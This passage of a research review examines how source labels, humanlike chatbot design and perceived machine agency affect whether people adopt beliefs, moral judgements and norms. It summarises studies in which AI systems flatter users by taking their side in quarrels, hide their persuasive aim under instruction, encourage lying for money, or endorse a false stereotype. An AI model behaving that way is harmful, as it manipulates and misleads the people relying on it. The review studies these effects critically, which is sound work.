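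Judging by the numbers of participants, Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each share of AI agents. Groups can drift towards different conventions by chance, so another group with the same mix might have had a different result. The exact shares at which agreement breaks down and returns are therefore very uncertain. In another group that was one-third AI but used a weaker language model, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53.

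The agents' influence may have had little to do with how people saw them. From the start, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's, and the agents changed their wording less from round to round. A player who keeps meeting partners who write nearly the same thing has a good reason to write it too, whether those partners are people or machines. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, the group agreed less, but the agents had more influence over the ideas in the group's descriptions.

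Players' willingness to copy a partner does seem related to whether they believed the partner was a human or an AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, said whether they thought the partner had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups where up to half the members were AI agents, people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI. Across all the mixed groups, the gap was 0.46 points after adjustment for factors such as how similar the partner's description was to their own. In the group that was three-quarters AI, the gap reversed, and people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they took for AI.

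People's beliefs about whether their partner was an AI weren't randomly assigned, so these results don't establish that people resist norms from machines until machines are in the majority. People guessed who their partner was after reading what the partner had written, and the AI agents did write differently from humans. Someone who found "an asymmetrical arrangement of triangles" dull might have been unwilling to use it and also guessed that an AI wrote it, without the guess affecting their willingness. Or they might have disliked the description first and guessed that an AI wrote it because they disliked it. The adjustments don't account for how vivid or natural a description was.

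The reversal is weaker evidence still, because it comes from the ratings of six people. In their group, the wording that sounded like an AI was also the most likely to match the next partner's and earn money, so they could have become more willing to use it without thinking better of AI. The 0.46-point gap is also probably less certain than its published margin of error suggests, since the analysis treats 495 ratings from 55 people as independent. The analysis also groups "not sure" answers with partners judged to be human.

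All of these ratings measure what people said in hindsight about adopting a description, not whether they used it. A stronger test would show players the same description, randomly tell half that a person wrote it and half that an AI did, and record what they write in the next round.

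## The same message labelled as human or as AI

Researchers can keep a message the same and vary only who they say wrote it, to separate the effect of people's beliefs about the source from the effect of the message itself. For example, one group of children might read on a card that a classmate thinks teasing is OK, while another group reads the same sentence credited to a chatbot. Researchers assign the label at random, so it can't depend on how the message is worded, as people's guesses about their partners in the shape-naming game could.

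### Real source and stated source

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested every combination of real and stated source. Their 200 participants, 50 for each combination, saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an answer from either an image-recognition program or another person, and could change their own. The researchers told half of the participants the truth about the answer's source. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the two answers differed.

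| Real source | Participants told it was an AI | Participants told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The real source is the same within each row, so the difference between the columns shows the effect of the label. On average, saying that the answer came from an AI made people 18 percentage points more likely to switch. The real source made a difference of only 3 points between answers with the same label. If Glickman and Sharot had labelled every answer truthfully, they would have compared 32.7% with 11.3% and couldn't have said how much of the gap was due to people's beliefs about the source. However, they recruited the two mislabelled groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

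The program labelled faces as sad too often, and participants gradually picked up this bias. Their own first answers, given before they saw the program's, became 6.4 percentage points more likely to be "sad" when they knew it was an AI and 3.9 points more likely when they thought it was a person. Because this shift carried over to new faces, it is closer to private acceptance than switching an answer would be. The actual source of the answers clearly affected the shift, but the evidence that the label did is weaker.

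Telling people that an AI wrote something may change how much of a mind they think the writer has, but it may also change what they think the writer knows and wants. The effect of a label therefore can't show which of these beliefs caused it. Participants may well have assumed that a trained program would be good at averaging faces, whether or not it could think. According to *Human or machine?*, a review of research on source beliefs, labels have the most effect when the message itself gives people little information.

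The label may have mattered so much here because participants saw only "more sad" or "more happy", with no reasons to weigh. Most other label experiments use messages that give reasons, so their labels may matter less. Most also use text from only one real source. Such experiments can estimate the effect of a label but not that of the real source (*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, 2026).

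### Talking people out of false beliefs

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 adults describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The language model GPT-4o then tried to talk them out of it in two rounds of messages. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert.

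Participants' confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and their confidence in other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor instructing the model to sound more like a person made a significant difference. This fits the content accounts, as does *Just the Facts* (2026), which linked larger reductions in conspiracy beliefs to factual arguments rather than to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy.

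The label was ambiguous because the researchers never said the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described the expert as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The word "expert" also suggests knowledge. If people trust experts but think machines are more neutral, these effects could have cancelled out.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and got a different result. The final sample was 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Some discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, while a control group chatted with it about the fire department. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 among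 those who thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The difference was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2), or a *d* of 0.30.

The true gap may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a person, and people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. The published figures imply that 182 people remained in that group. Including the 87 would reduce the gap to about 4 points if they had responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, and to about 1.7 points if they had not changed their minds at all.

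Perceived motive is a more plausible explanation for the human label's advantage than assumed expertise, since a communication student is hardly an authority on COVID-19. Participants rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI (*d* = 0.52) and as less of a threat to their freedom to decide, which is the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. People who saw their partner as more neutral also changed their minds more. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have improved their view of their partner.

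Ballot and colleagues also measured perceived agency by asking people in the AI-label group questions such as whether the AI could have chosen not to respond as it did. The answers were almost unrelated to how much people changed their minds (a correlation of 0.02). With 185 people, a true correlation above about 0.16 is unlikely. So people seem to have been easier to persuade when they believed they were talking to a person, but not when they saw more agency in an AI.

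Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of chatbots. In some other studies of false beliefs, people were also persuaded more by messages attributed to humans. Boissin and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when they seemed to come from a human expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, though strong arguments partly offset this.

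### Opinions about what to allow

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four policies. The researchers credited the message to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or did not say who wrote it. One policy was allowing colleges to pay student athletes, which is closer to a question about norms because it concerns what people ought to permit.

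The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. People who were told an AI had written the message moved 1.0 point less than those who were told a person had, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. So a large penalty for AI is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the 86 people who didn't believe the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points and only just missed statistical significance. Among older participants, the gap was about 3 points.

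Calling both sources experts makes the comparison fairer than one between an "AI" and an "expert". But Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that people may give less weight to a claim that an AI is an expert. They also chose policies that few people had strong views about, so the results may not apply to strongly held norms.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how learning about a chatbot's motive affects people. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, like those now required in the European Union. A third group saw the same notice and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

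| What participants saw | Average rise in support, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label alone gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of each group, including the one with no label, realised they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if people had thought the chatbot was human. It does show that learning about a machine's motive can halve its influence without changing whether people think it is a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell which part of the instructions mattered, and the instruction that the chatbot hide its aim may have put people off more than the aim itself. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar result for conversations about economics, where ChatGPT was less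 persuasive if people thought it was politically biased.

If motive matters this much, it could make people respond differently to human and AI labels even when perceived agency has no effect. It could also hide an effect of agency. For example, a child might think a classmate understands teasing better than a chatbot does, but suspect that the classmate wants to get away with teasing.

### Lying for money

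*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) measured both behaviour and beliefs about norms. In the study, 1,817 adults rolled a die in private and were offered £0.50 for each point they reported. They could lie because nobody could check the roll. Most first read a short piece of advice, written by another person or by the language model GPT-J, that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Some knew whether a person or an AI had written it, while the others knew only that each was equally likely.

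If everyone were honest, the average report would be 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.98. Those who read advice to lie reported about 4.6, whether it came from a person or an AI and whether or not they knew which. When readers didn't know the source, the effect of AI advice was a *d* of about 0.4. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, so people seem to have welcomed a reason to do what paid them more. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reported much the same result from an earlier experiment with the older model GPT-2.

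Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie changed their average report by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.29. The label could therefore have removed at most about 40% of the advice's effect. This is also a milder test than changing the label from human to AI, because people who saw no label already knew that the writer might be an AI.

Leib and colleagues saw reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Norms come from people, so a person's advice might be better evidence of what people approve of. But a model trained on huge amounts of human writing might give a better idea of what most people think than one stranger does. So after the die roll, the researchers asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how appropriate and how common it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. The table shows the average ratings from participants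 who knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

| Belief about over-reporting | After advice to be honest | After advice to lie |
|---|---|---|
| How appropriate it is (injunctive norm) | 26 | 34 |
| How common it is (descriptive norm) | 67 | 76 |

These are among the few direct measurements of adults' norms in this literature. The effect of the advice did not differ significantly between AI and human writers, but for injunctive norms the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points in one direction to 4 in the other, while the advice itself changed the rating by only 8 points. For descriptive norms, the difference could be up to about 7 points, compared with an effect of 9 points for the advice. Participants also gave their ratings after reporting their rolls, so those who had lied may have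 rated lying as common or appropriate to excuse themselves.

### Moral dilemmas

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used the trolley problem to test moral rules. Some participants judged whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and others whether it is right to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. Before answering, each participant read an argument for or against sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT wrote all the arguments, but the researchers credited half of them to "a moral advisor".

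The arguments influenced people's judgements in both dilemmas and under both labels. In the dilemma about diverting the trolley, the label made no detectable difference to the arguments' effect (*p* = 0.62). In the bridge dilemma, the arguments had more effect when they were attributed to the "moral advisor", but the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.054). The bridge result is too uncertain to support Krügel and colleagues' description of the effects as almost the same.

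The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who later correctly identified both their adviser and its advice. People who remember that ChatGPT advised them may differ from people who remember "a moral advisor", so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The label "a moral advisor" also suggests a person but doesn't specify one. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. Advice from ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as advice from an expert, though each failed to influence some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

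Reasons may matter more than labels here too. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), an AI voice that gave brief reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as a unanimous group of people did, while one that gave only answers had less influence. Participants' spoken answers differed from their private written ones 56% of the time in front of the human group, compared with 3% with the AI that gave reasons. The groups did not hear the same words, so the experiment doesn't test labels, but it suggests that machines have less normative influence than people even when they change judgements as much.

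### Cooperation and liking

In the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the answer depends a lot on what researchers measure. Negative numbers in the table mean that people showed less of the response with a machine than with a human partner who performed equally well.

| Response | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking advice and other alignment | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
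| Relying on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Saying they trust the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |

People rely on machines about as much as on other people, but they like machines less and are much less generous to them. None of these categories measures whether people adopt a norm. Moral engagement and sharing come closest, but they concern how people treat the partner. Someone who keeps more money when playing against a computer may think the computer has no use for it.

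Many of the studies also changed appearance along with the label, since a robot and a person look different. People liked the machine less than the human partner when the two looked different (*g* = −0.54), but almost equally when they looked the same (*g* = −0.06). The gap in perceived competence also shrank, from −0.61 to −0.17. So some of the apparent dislike of machines may come more from how they look than from people knowing they are machines.

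An earlier meta-analysis by Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), *Avatars versus Agents*, compared virtual figures that people believed a person controlled with figures they believed a computer controlled. The supposedly human-controlled figures had more social influence. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the analysis combined feelings, perceptions, task performance and bodily reactions into a single measure of influence. If people like human partners more but follow both kinds equally, this average will still show more "influence" for humans.

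### What people say about AI advice and what they do

In surveys and hypothetical scenarios cited by Leib and colleagues, people were reluctant to use AI for moral decisions such as parole. People also often rate a message lower when they think an AI wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants trusted comments labelled as AI-written less than comments labelled as written jointly by a person and an AI. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an experiment in which people rated AI-written pro-vaccination messages above official ones when they didn't know the source, but preferred the official ones when they did.

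Even ratings don't always favour people. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice whichever label it carried, though nearly a third failed a check of whether they remembered the task. A label may also matter only when it distinguishes some messages from others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people trusted an Airbnb host's profile less when they thought an AI had written it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles.

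People's stated aversion to machines may partly reflect how researchers ask about it. Zhou and colleagues report that people who only imagined an interaction rated machines well below humans on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (*g* = −0.71). Among people who actually interacted with the partner, the difference disappeared (*g* = 0.08). The two sets of studies also differed in other ways, but people may well have imagined a colder machine than the one they would have met.

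People are also poor judges of how much advice has influenced them. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without advice, 80% said yes. But the judgements participants said they would have made without advice depended on which argument they had read. In the bridge dilemma, people recognised some of the moral advisor's influence but not ChatGPT's. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people judged the movement of dots with help from several algorithms. They thought that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally.

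Ikeda found no link between people's trust in AI and how much its advice affected them, so someone who distrusts AI may still learn from it. However, AI labels can change beliefs. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, so the label removes a reason to believe the claim, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is no weaker because a program wrote it.

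*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style and found no correlation between how much they changed people's attitudes and how much they changed behaviour such as signing petitions. Most label experiments measure only judgements or opinions, so a label that doesn't change these might still affect behaviour. The die-rolling experiment is the main evidence on behaviour, because participants could earn real money by acting on the advice.

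## Humanlike design and attributed minds in advice to adults

Most adults who ask a chatbot for advice know it is a program, but its designers can still give it a name, a face, a warm manner or a typing animation. If these features make the program seem to have more of a mind, and if people learn more from machines that seem to have minds, a company could change what its users think is right without changing the advice. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by varying how a machine looks and talks, or what they tell people about its mind, with participants who know it is a machine.

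### Trust in automation

The idea that humanlike machines have more influence draws heavily on research into when people rely on automation. *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots* (Frazier, McCurry and colleagues, 2022) quotes Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See argued that trust should match the machine's reliability. Suppose a navigation program picks the fastest route nine times out of ten. A driver who always ignores it wastes time, while one who follows it onto a flooded road trusts it too much. Because a friendly voice doesn't improve the routes, any trust it adds helps only drivers who trusted the program too little.

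Several studies found that humanlike features increase trust. Colombatto and colleagues cite work by Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) and others in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, though these had nothing to do with how well it drove. They also cite de Visser and colleagues (2016), who found that people were slower to lose trust in a humanlike agent after seeing it make mistakes. Good manners can have a similar effect. In a flight-simulator study by Parasuraman and Miller (2004), a computer that was patient and did not interrupt could make up for being unreliable.

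These studies measured reliance or feelings of trust, neither of which shows that people learned norms. For example, a passenger can let a talking car steer without learning from it how people ought to drive. Even for reliance, the effect of humanlike design may be smaller than people's answers suggest. Kulms and Kopp (2019) found that humanlikeness affected people's reported trust more than their behavior, which depended more on how accurate the advice was.

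Frazier and colleagues also describe an experiment more directly about norms. Kim and colleagues (2021) tested moral advice meant to discourage cheating, and people were more willing to accept it from a person than from the robot Nao. But this doesn't show that a more humanlike robot would have been more persuasive.

### A chatbot called Alex

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with the language model GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food, and then 68% rated it as humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. But when the researchers asked people to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned how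 the conversation flowed and 23% how fast the chatbot replied. The 75% may reflect the questionnaire more than people's beliefs, because even someone who has never wondered whether a chatbot is conscious has to choose an answer.

The second experiment varied the chatbot's design and included 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some used a chatbot with a human emoji and a name such as Alex, which wrote informally and varied its speed. Others used one with a robot emoji and uniform, neutral replies. The researchers also told each chatbot to be either warm and interested in the user or mainly factual. On a five-point scale, the name and informal style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points, the warmth by 0.18, and the two together by 0.39.

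Participants also played a trust game, in which a player gives points to a partner in the hope of getting more back. They gave almost exactly as much to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.002), and the researchers' tests suggest that a difference as large as 0.20 is very unlikely. Participants engaged more in conversation with the most humanlike version (*d* = 0.25), but that version also wrote more, which may have encouraged them.

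This is good evidence that humanlike design doesn't greatly increase trust in an everyday chat, but weaker evidence about the effect of perceived agency. The design had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed, so it probably didn't make people think the chatbot was better at reasoning. It also raised perceived humanlikeness by only about a third of a standard deviation. If trust rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived humanlikeness, a substantial effect, the design would have raised trust by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which even this experiment was too small to detect reliably.

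Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasise that the effects differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design led people to say they trusted the AI more and saw it more as a friend. In Japan, the chatbot with a human name but a factual manner had the opposite effect. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. There are 108 estimates, covering six outcomes, three humanlike versions and six countries, and about five would be statistically significant by chance if design had no effect anywhere. People in Egypt, India and Japan did not find even the most humanlike version significantly more humanlike, so the Japanese participants may have been reacting to something else, such as the emojis or the slower replies.

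Reactions may also differ within a country. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied whether a system spoke aloud and whether it called itself "I" or "The system". Among 1,530 American adults, the youngest generation responded differently from the older ones.

### Who was in the wrong?

Deciding who behaved badly in a quarrel has much more to do with norms than giving points to a chatbot does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 804 people read about conflicts based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged that the writer was in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum, in either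 a humanlike or a machine-like style. Imagining themselves as the writer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

People who read a supportive response from the AI rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and were about 1.5 points less willing to make amends. The AI's style had no significant effect on either rating and did not change the effect of a supportive response. With about 400 people reading each style, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, so a humanlike style probably has little effect on this kind of judgement.

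Cheng and colleagues published a later version in *Science* in March 2026. According to The Decoder, style did moderately affect how much people trusted the AI on moral matters, but still not their judgements. As in the research on automation, design seems to change people's feelings about a machine more easily than what they take from it.

However, participants read only one response to somebody else's problem, and a humanlike style might matter more in a long conversation. Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI. A supportive AI made people feel about 1 point more in the right, but the researchers did not vary how humanlike it was.

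It is also unclear whether anyone in these experiments learned a norm. Someone can still believe that people should keep their promises but change their mind about whether they broke one. The supportive responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so participants may have had less reason to blame themselves. To find out whether participants had adopted a more lenient rule, the researchers would have had to ask them about a new quarrel between other people.

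### A false claim about women and maths

Humanlike design did change beliefs in a series of experiments on stereotypes. In *Stereo-typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2024), 990 people used a chatbot that endorsed the false claim that men are better than women at maths. For some participants, the text appeared gradually, as if the chatbot were typing. Women who saw this animation believed the claim more and were more willing to share it. The animation adds no argument, so the effect is hard to explain if only a message's content matters.

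Later versions of the research describe the affected group more narrowly. *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,065 Americans. Politically conservative women rated the claim as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. The latest version, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments with 2,774 people. In the last experiment, a chatbot repeated a different stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and the researchers found an indirect influence on liberal women.

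The researchers suggest that people are easiest to influence when a stereotype concerns their own group and fits their politics. This is plausible, but, as with the doll and the adult who approved of teasing, a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lifelike features raised belief by 6 points among conservative women and by 2 points among liberal women, each with a standard error of 2. The first effect would be statistically significant, but neither the second effect nor the 4-point gap between the groups would be. Preregistration reduces the risk that researchers pick out a group because it happens to show an effect, but it doesn't replace a direct comparison of the groups.

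Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the lifelike features worked by making the chatbot seem more trustworthy and more like it had a mind, which made the stereotype more believable. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which relies on the *a* × *b* calculation from the opening section and has the same weakness, since the researchers randomly assigned the features but not women's impressions of the chatbot. A woman who already half-believed the stereotype may have thought better of a chatbot that agreed with her, and the researchers could then have mistaken her better impression, an effect of her belief, for its cause.

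The features may also have worked in some other way. Many commercial chatbots display their answers gradually, so the animation may have made this one look like a familiar, capable product. The researchers report ruling out one alternative cognitive explanation, but others remain. The finding for liberal women is the least certain, because an analysis can show an indirect effect even in a group whose average belief did not change.

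The belief that men are better at maths is a stereotype about ability, not a norm. People who hold it might go on to think that girls ought to choose other subjects, since people easily move from "is" to "ought", but these experiments measured only whether participants believed the claim or would share it. Machines can also affect stereotypes without seeming like anyone in particular. Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, had 1,881 people use a simulated image generator whose pictures of people in jobs such as physicist showed women and men in stereotypical, balanced or counter-stereotypical proportions. They report that biased pictures can affect people's implicit gender bias, meaning associations people may not be aware of.

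### Thinking and feeling

A lifelike chatbot may seem more intelligent, more able to feel or more pleasant, and these impressions could have different effects. In their experiment on advice about countries' populations, Colombatto and colleagues therefore asked people to rate ChatGPT's intelligence and its capacity for feeling separately. On average, people rated it 59 out of 100 for abilities such as reasoning and planning, but 12 for feelings such as happiness and fear. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched 58% of the time. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence 10 points higher switched roughly 3 or 4 percentage points more often.

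This confidence was unwarranted. The researchers had actually taken the advice from earlier participants, so it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. Participants who happened to receive better advice did not follow it more or think ChatGPT was more intelligent. This fits the account that people treat apparent intelligence as a sign of competence until they know a source's record.

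These are correlations, so something else may explain them. For example, familiarity with different products could affect both what people believe about a machine and how they use it. People who often used digital assistants such as Siri followed the advice more, while those who often used AI companions followed it less and thought ChatGPT was more conscious.

Whether people think a machine can feel may matter more when the question is about norms. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the capacity for emotion could be more relevant than intelligence in advice about relationships or mental health. An experiment on population sizes can't test this.

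*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people that manipulated beliefs about an AI's mind by describing it as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Calling the AI sentient did more than calling it autonomous to make people see a mind in it and care about how AIs are treated, but calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

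The researchers also found that describing the AI as sentient made it seem more autonomous, and that this effect was stronger than the effect of describing it as autonomous on how sentient it seemed. This makes it hard to test the effect of perceived sentience separately. If people accepted more moral advice from an AI described as sentient, they might be doing so because it also seemed more autonomous.

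Pauketat and colleagues did not measure whether people learned anything from the AI, and their results don't allow a confident prediction. People who want an AI to be treated well may have no interest in its opinions, and people who feel threatened by it may resist them. The researchers cite another study in which people playing the prisoner's dilemma had less trust in robots that expressed emotions than in robots that expressed moral values. A partner's values may matter more than its feelings in that game, because each player gains by betraying the other.

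People who see more of a mind in a machine don't always rely on it more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited language models with greater mental capacities, such as having intentions and remembering things. The machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs.

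In a second experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues had 604 people look up facts with the help of a language model. Their main finding about reliance was that the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, even though it had not changed how much of a mind people saw. The video explained how a language model produces text, and people who understand this may be quicker to notice when an answer makes no sense. If so, teaching people how a chatbot works could make them more careful without changing their view of its mind. However, the task was about facts, and a moral judgement can be consistent and still be wrong.

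### The authority of a prediction

People may also change their behaviour because they think a machine knows what they will do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking box B alone. But someone who thinks the AI can predict their choice may expect box B to contain the $3 only if they leave box A.

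The researchers presented the AI in three ways and compared each with a random device that decided what was in box B. The table shows how many people took only box B.

| How the AI appeared | With the AI | With the random device | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot image whose eyes followed the cursor | 41% | 26% | 15 points |
| Chatbot that asked personal questions | 42% | 15% | 27 points |
| Only the label "AI" | 45% | 15% | 30 points |

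The label alone had at least as much effect as the more humanlike versions. People thought the chatbot would predict their choice correctly 63% of the time, compared with 62% for the label, even though the researchers had told the chatbot to describe the participant's personality and say that it knew what they would do next. This suggests that the AI's influence came from its reputation as a predictor, which Naito and Shirado call "perceived predictive authority", and depended little on how humanlike it seemed.

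The robot image was tested in a separate experiment about ten months earlier, so its result isn't directly comparable with those for the chatbot and the label. The chatbot and the label were tested in the same experiment, but with about 150 people in each group, the chatbot could have increased the share taking only box B by up to about 8 percentage points or reduced it by up to 14.

It is also unclear whether people gave up the dollar because they thought the AI was a good predictor. If the AI is right with probability *p* whichever choice a person makes, someone who treats their own choice as a clue to the prediction should expect 3*p* dollars from taking only box B and 1 + 3(1 − *p*) dollars from taking both. Taking only box B is better if *p* is above two thirds. But people estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, so they should have expected $1.86 from box B alone and $2.14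 from both. People who took only box B also didn't give significantly higher estimates than people who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely their actions match what they expect themselves to do.

In a third experiment, an AI predictor had no more influence than a human expert. The 303 participants imagined similar choices, such as whether to turn down an interview when another company had already predicted what they would do. They made the choice corresponding to taking only box B 37% of the time when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had. Some participants thought it more appropriate for people than for AI to make such predictions.

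The AI in these experiments gave no advice, and neither choice was morally wrong. The results would be relevant to norms if people also treated AI as an authority on what others do. People might then believe a chatbot's claim that "most people would apologise", and giving it a name and a face might make little difference. But Naito and Shirado did not test this, and people may accept that an AI can predict behaviour without accepting its advice on how they ought to behave.

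### When behaviour makes a machine seem like an agent

A link between perceived agency and influence could also run in the other direction, if a machine's behaviour affects how much of an agent it seems. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with the robot Nao. Twice after losing a round, the robot cheated some players by changing its hand gesture and announcing that it had won. With others, it cursed, insulted the player, or just stretched its hand.

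Players reacted emotionally to all three kinds of bad behaviour, but only the cheating robot seemed significantly more like an agent than the robot that stretched its hand. Two coders, who didn't know which robot each player had met, read the players' written descriptions for signs that they saw the robot as an agent or as having beliefs, intentions or desires. They counted phrases such as "rigged the game in his own favor". Counting such phrases may exaggerate the effect, because it is hard to describe cheating without mentioning an intention. The direct comparisons of cheating with cursing and insults were not significant, and with 20 people per group, the study can't show that cheating had more effect than either.

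Frazier and colleagues found nearly the opposite when 122 people watched a video of a robot in a queue or a lift. The robot either behaved politely or pushed in and crowded someone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the polite robot as acting more intentionally (6.1 against 5.4) and more aware of its actions (5.8 against 4.9).

The two results may be compatible if what matters is whether the behaviour seems purposeful. A robot that changes its gesture after losing looks as if it wants to win, whereas one that rolls into a queue may look badly programmed. Yasuda and colleagues describe an earlier study by Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot that cheated to win seemed more like an agent than one that cheated to lose or tie.

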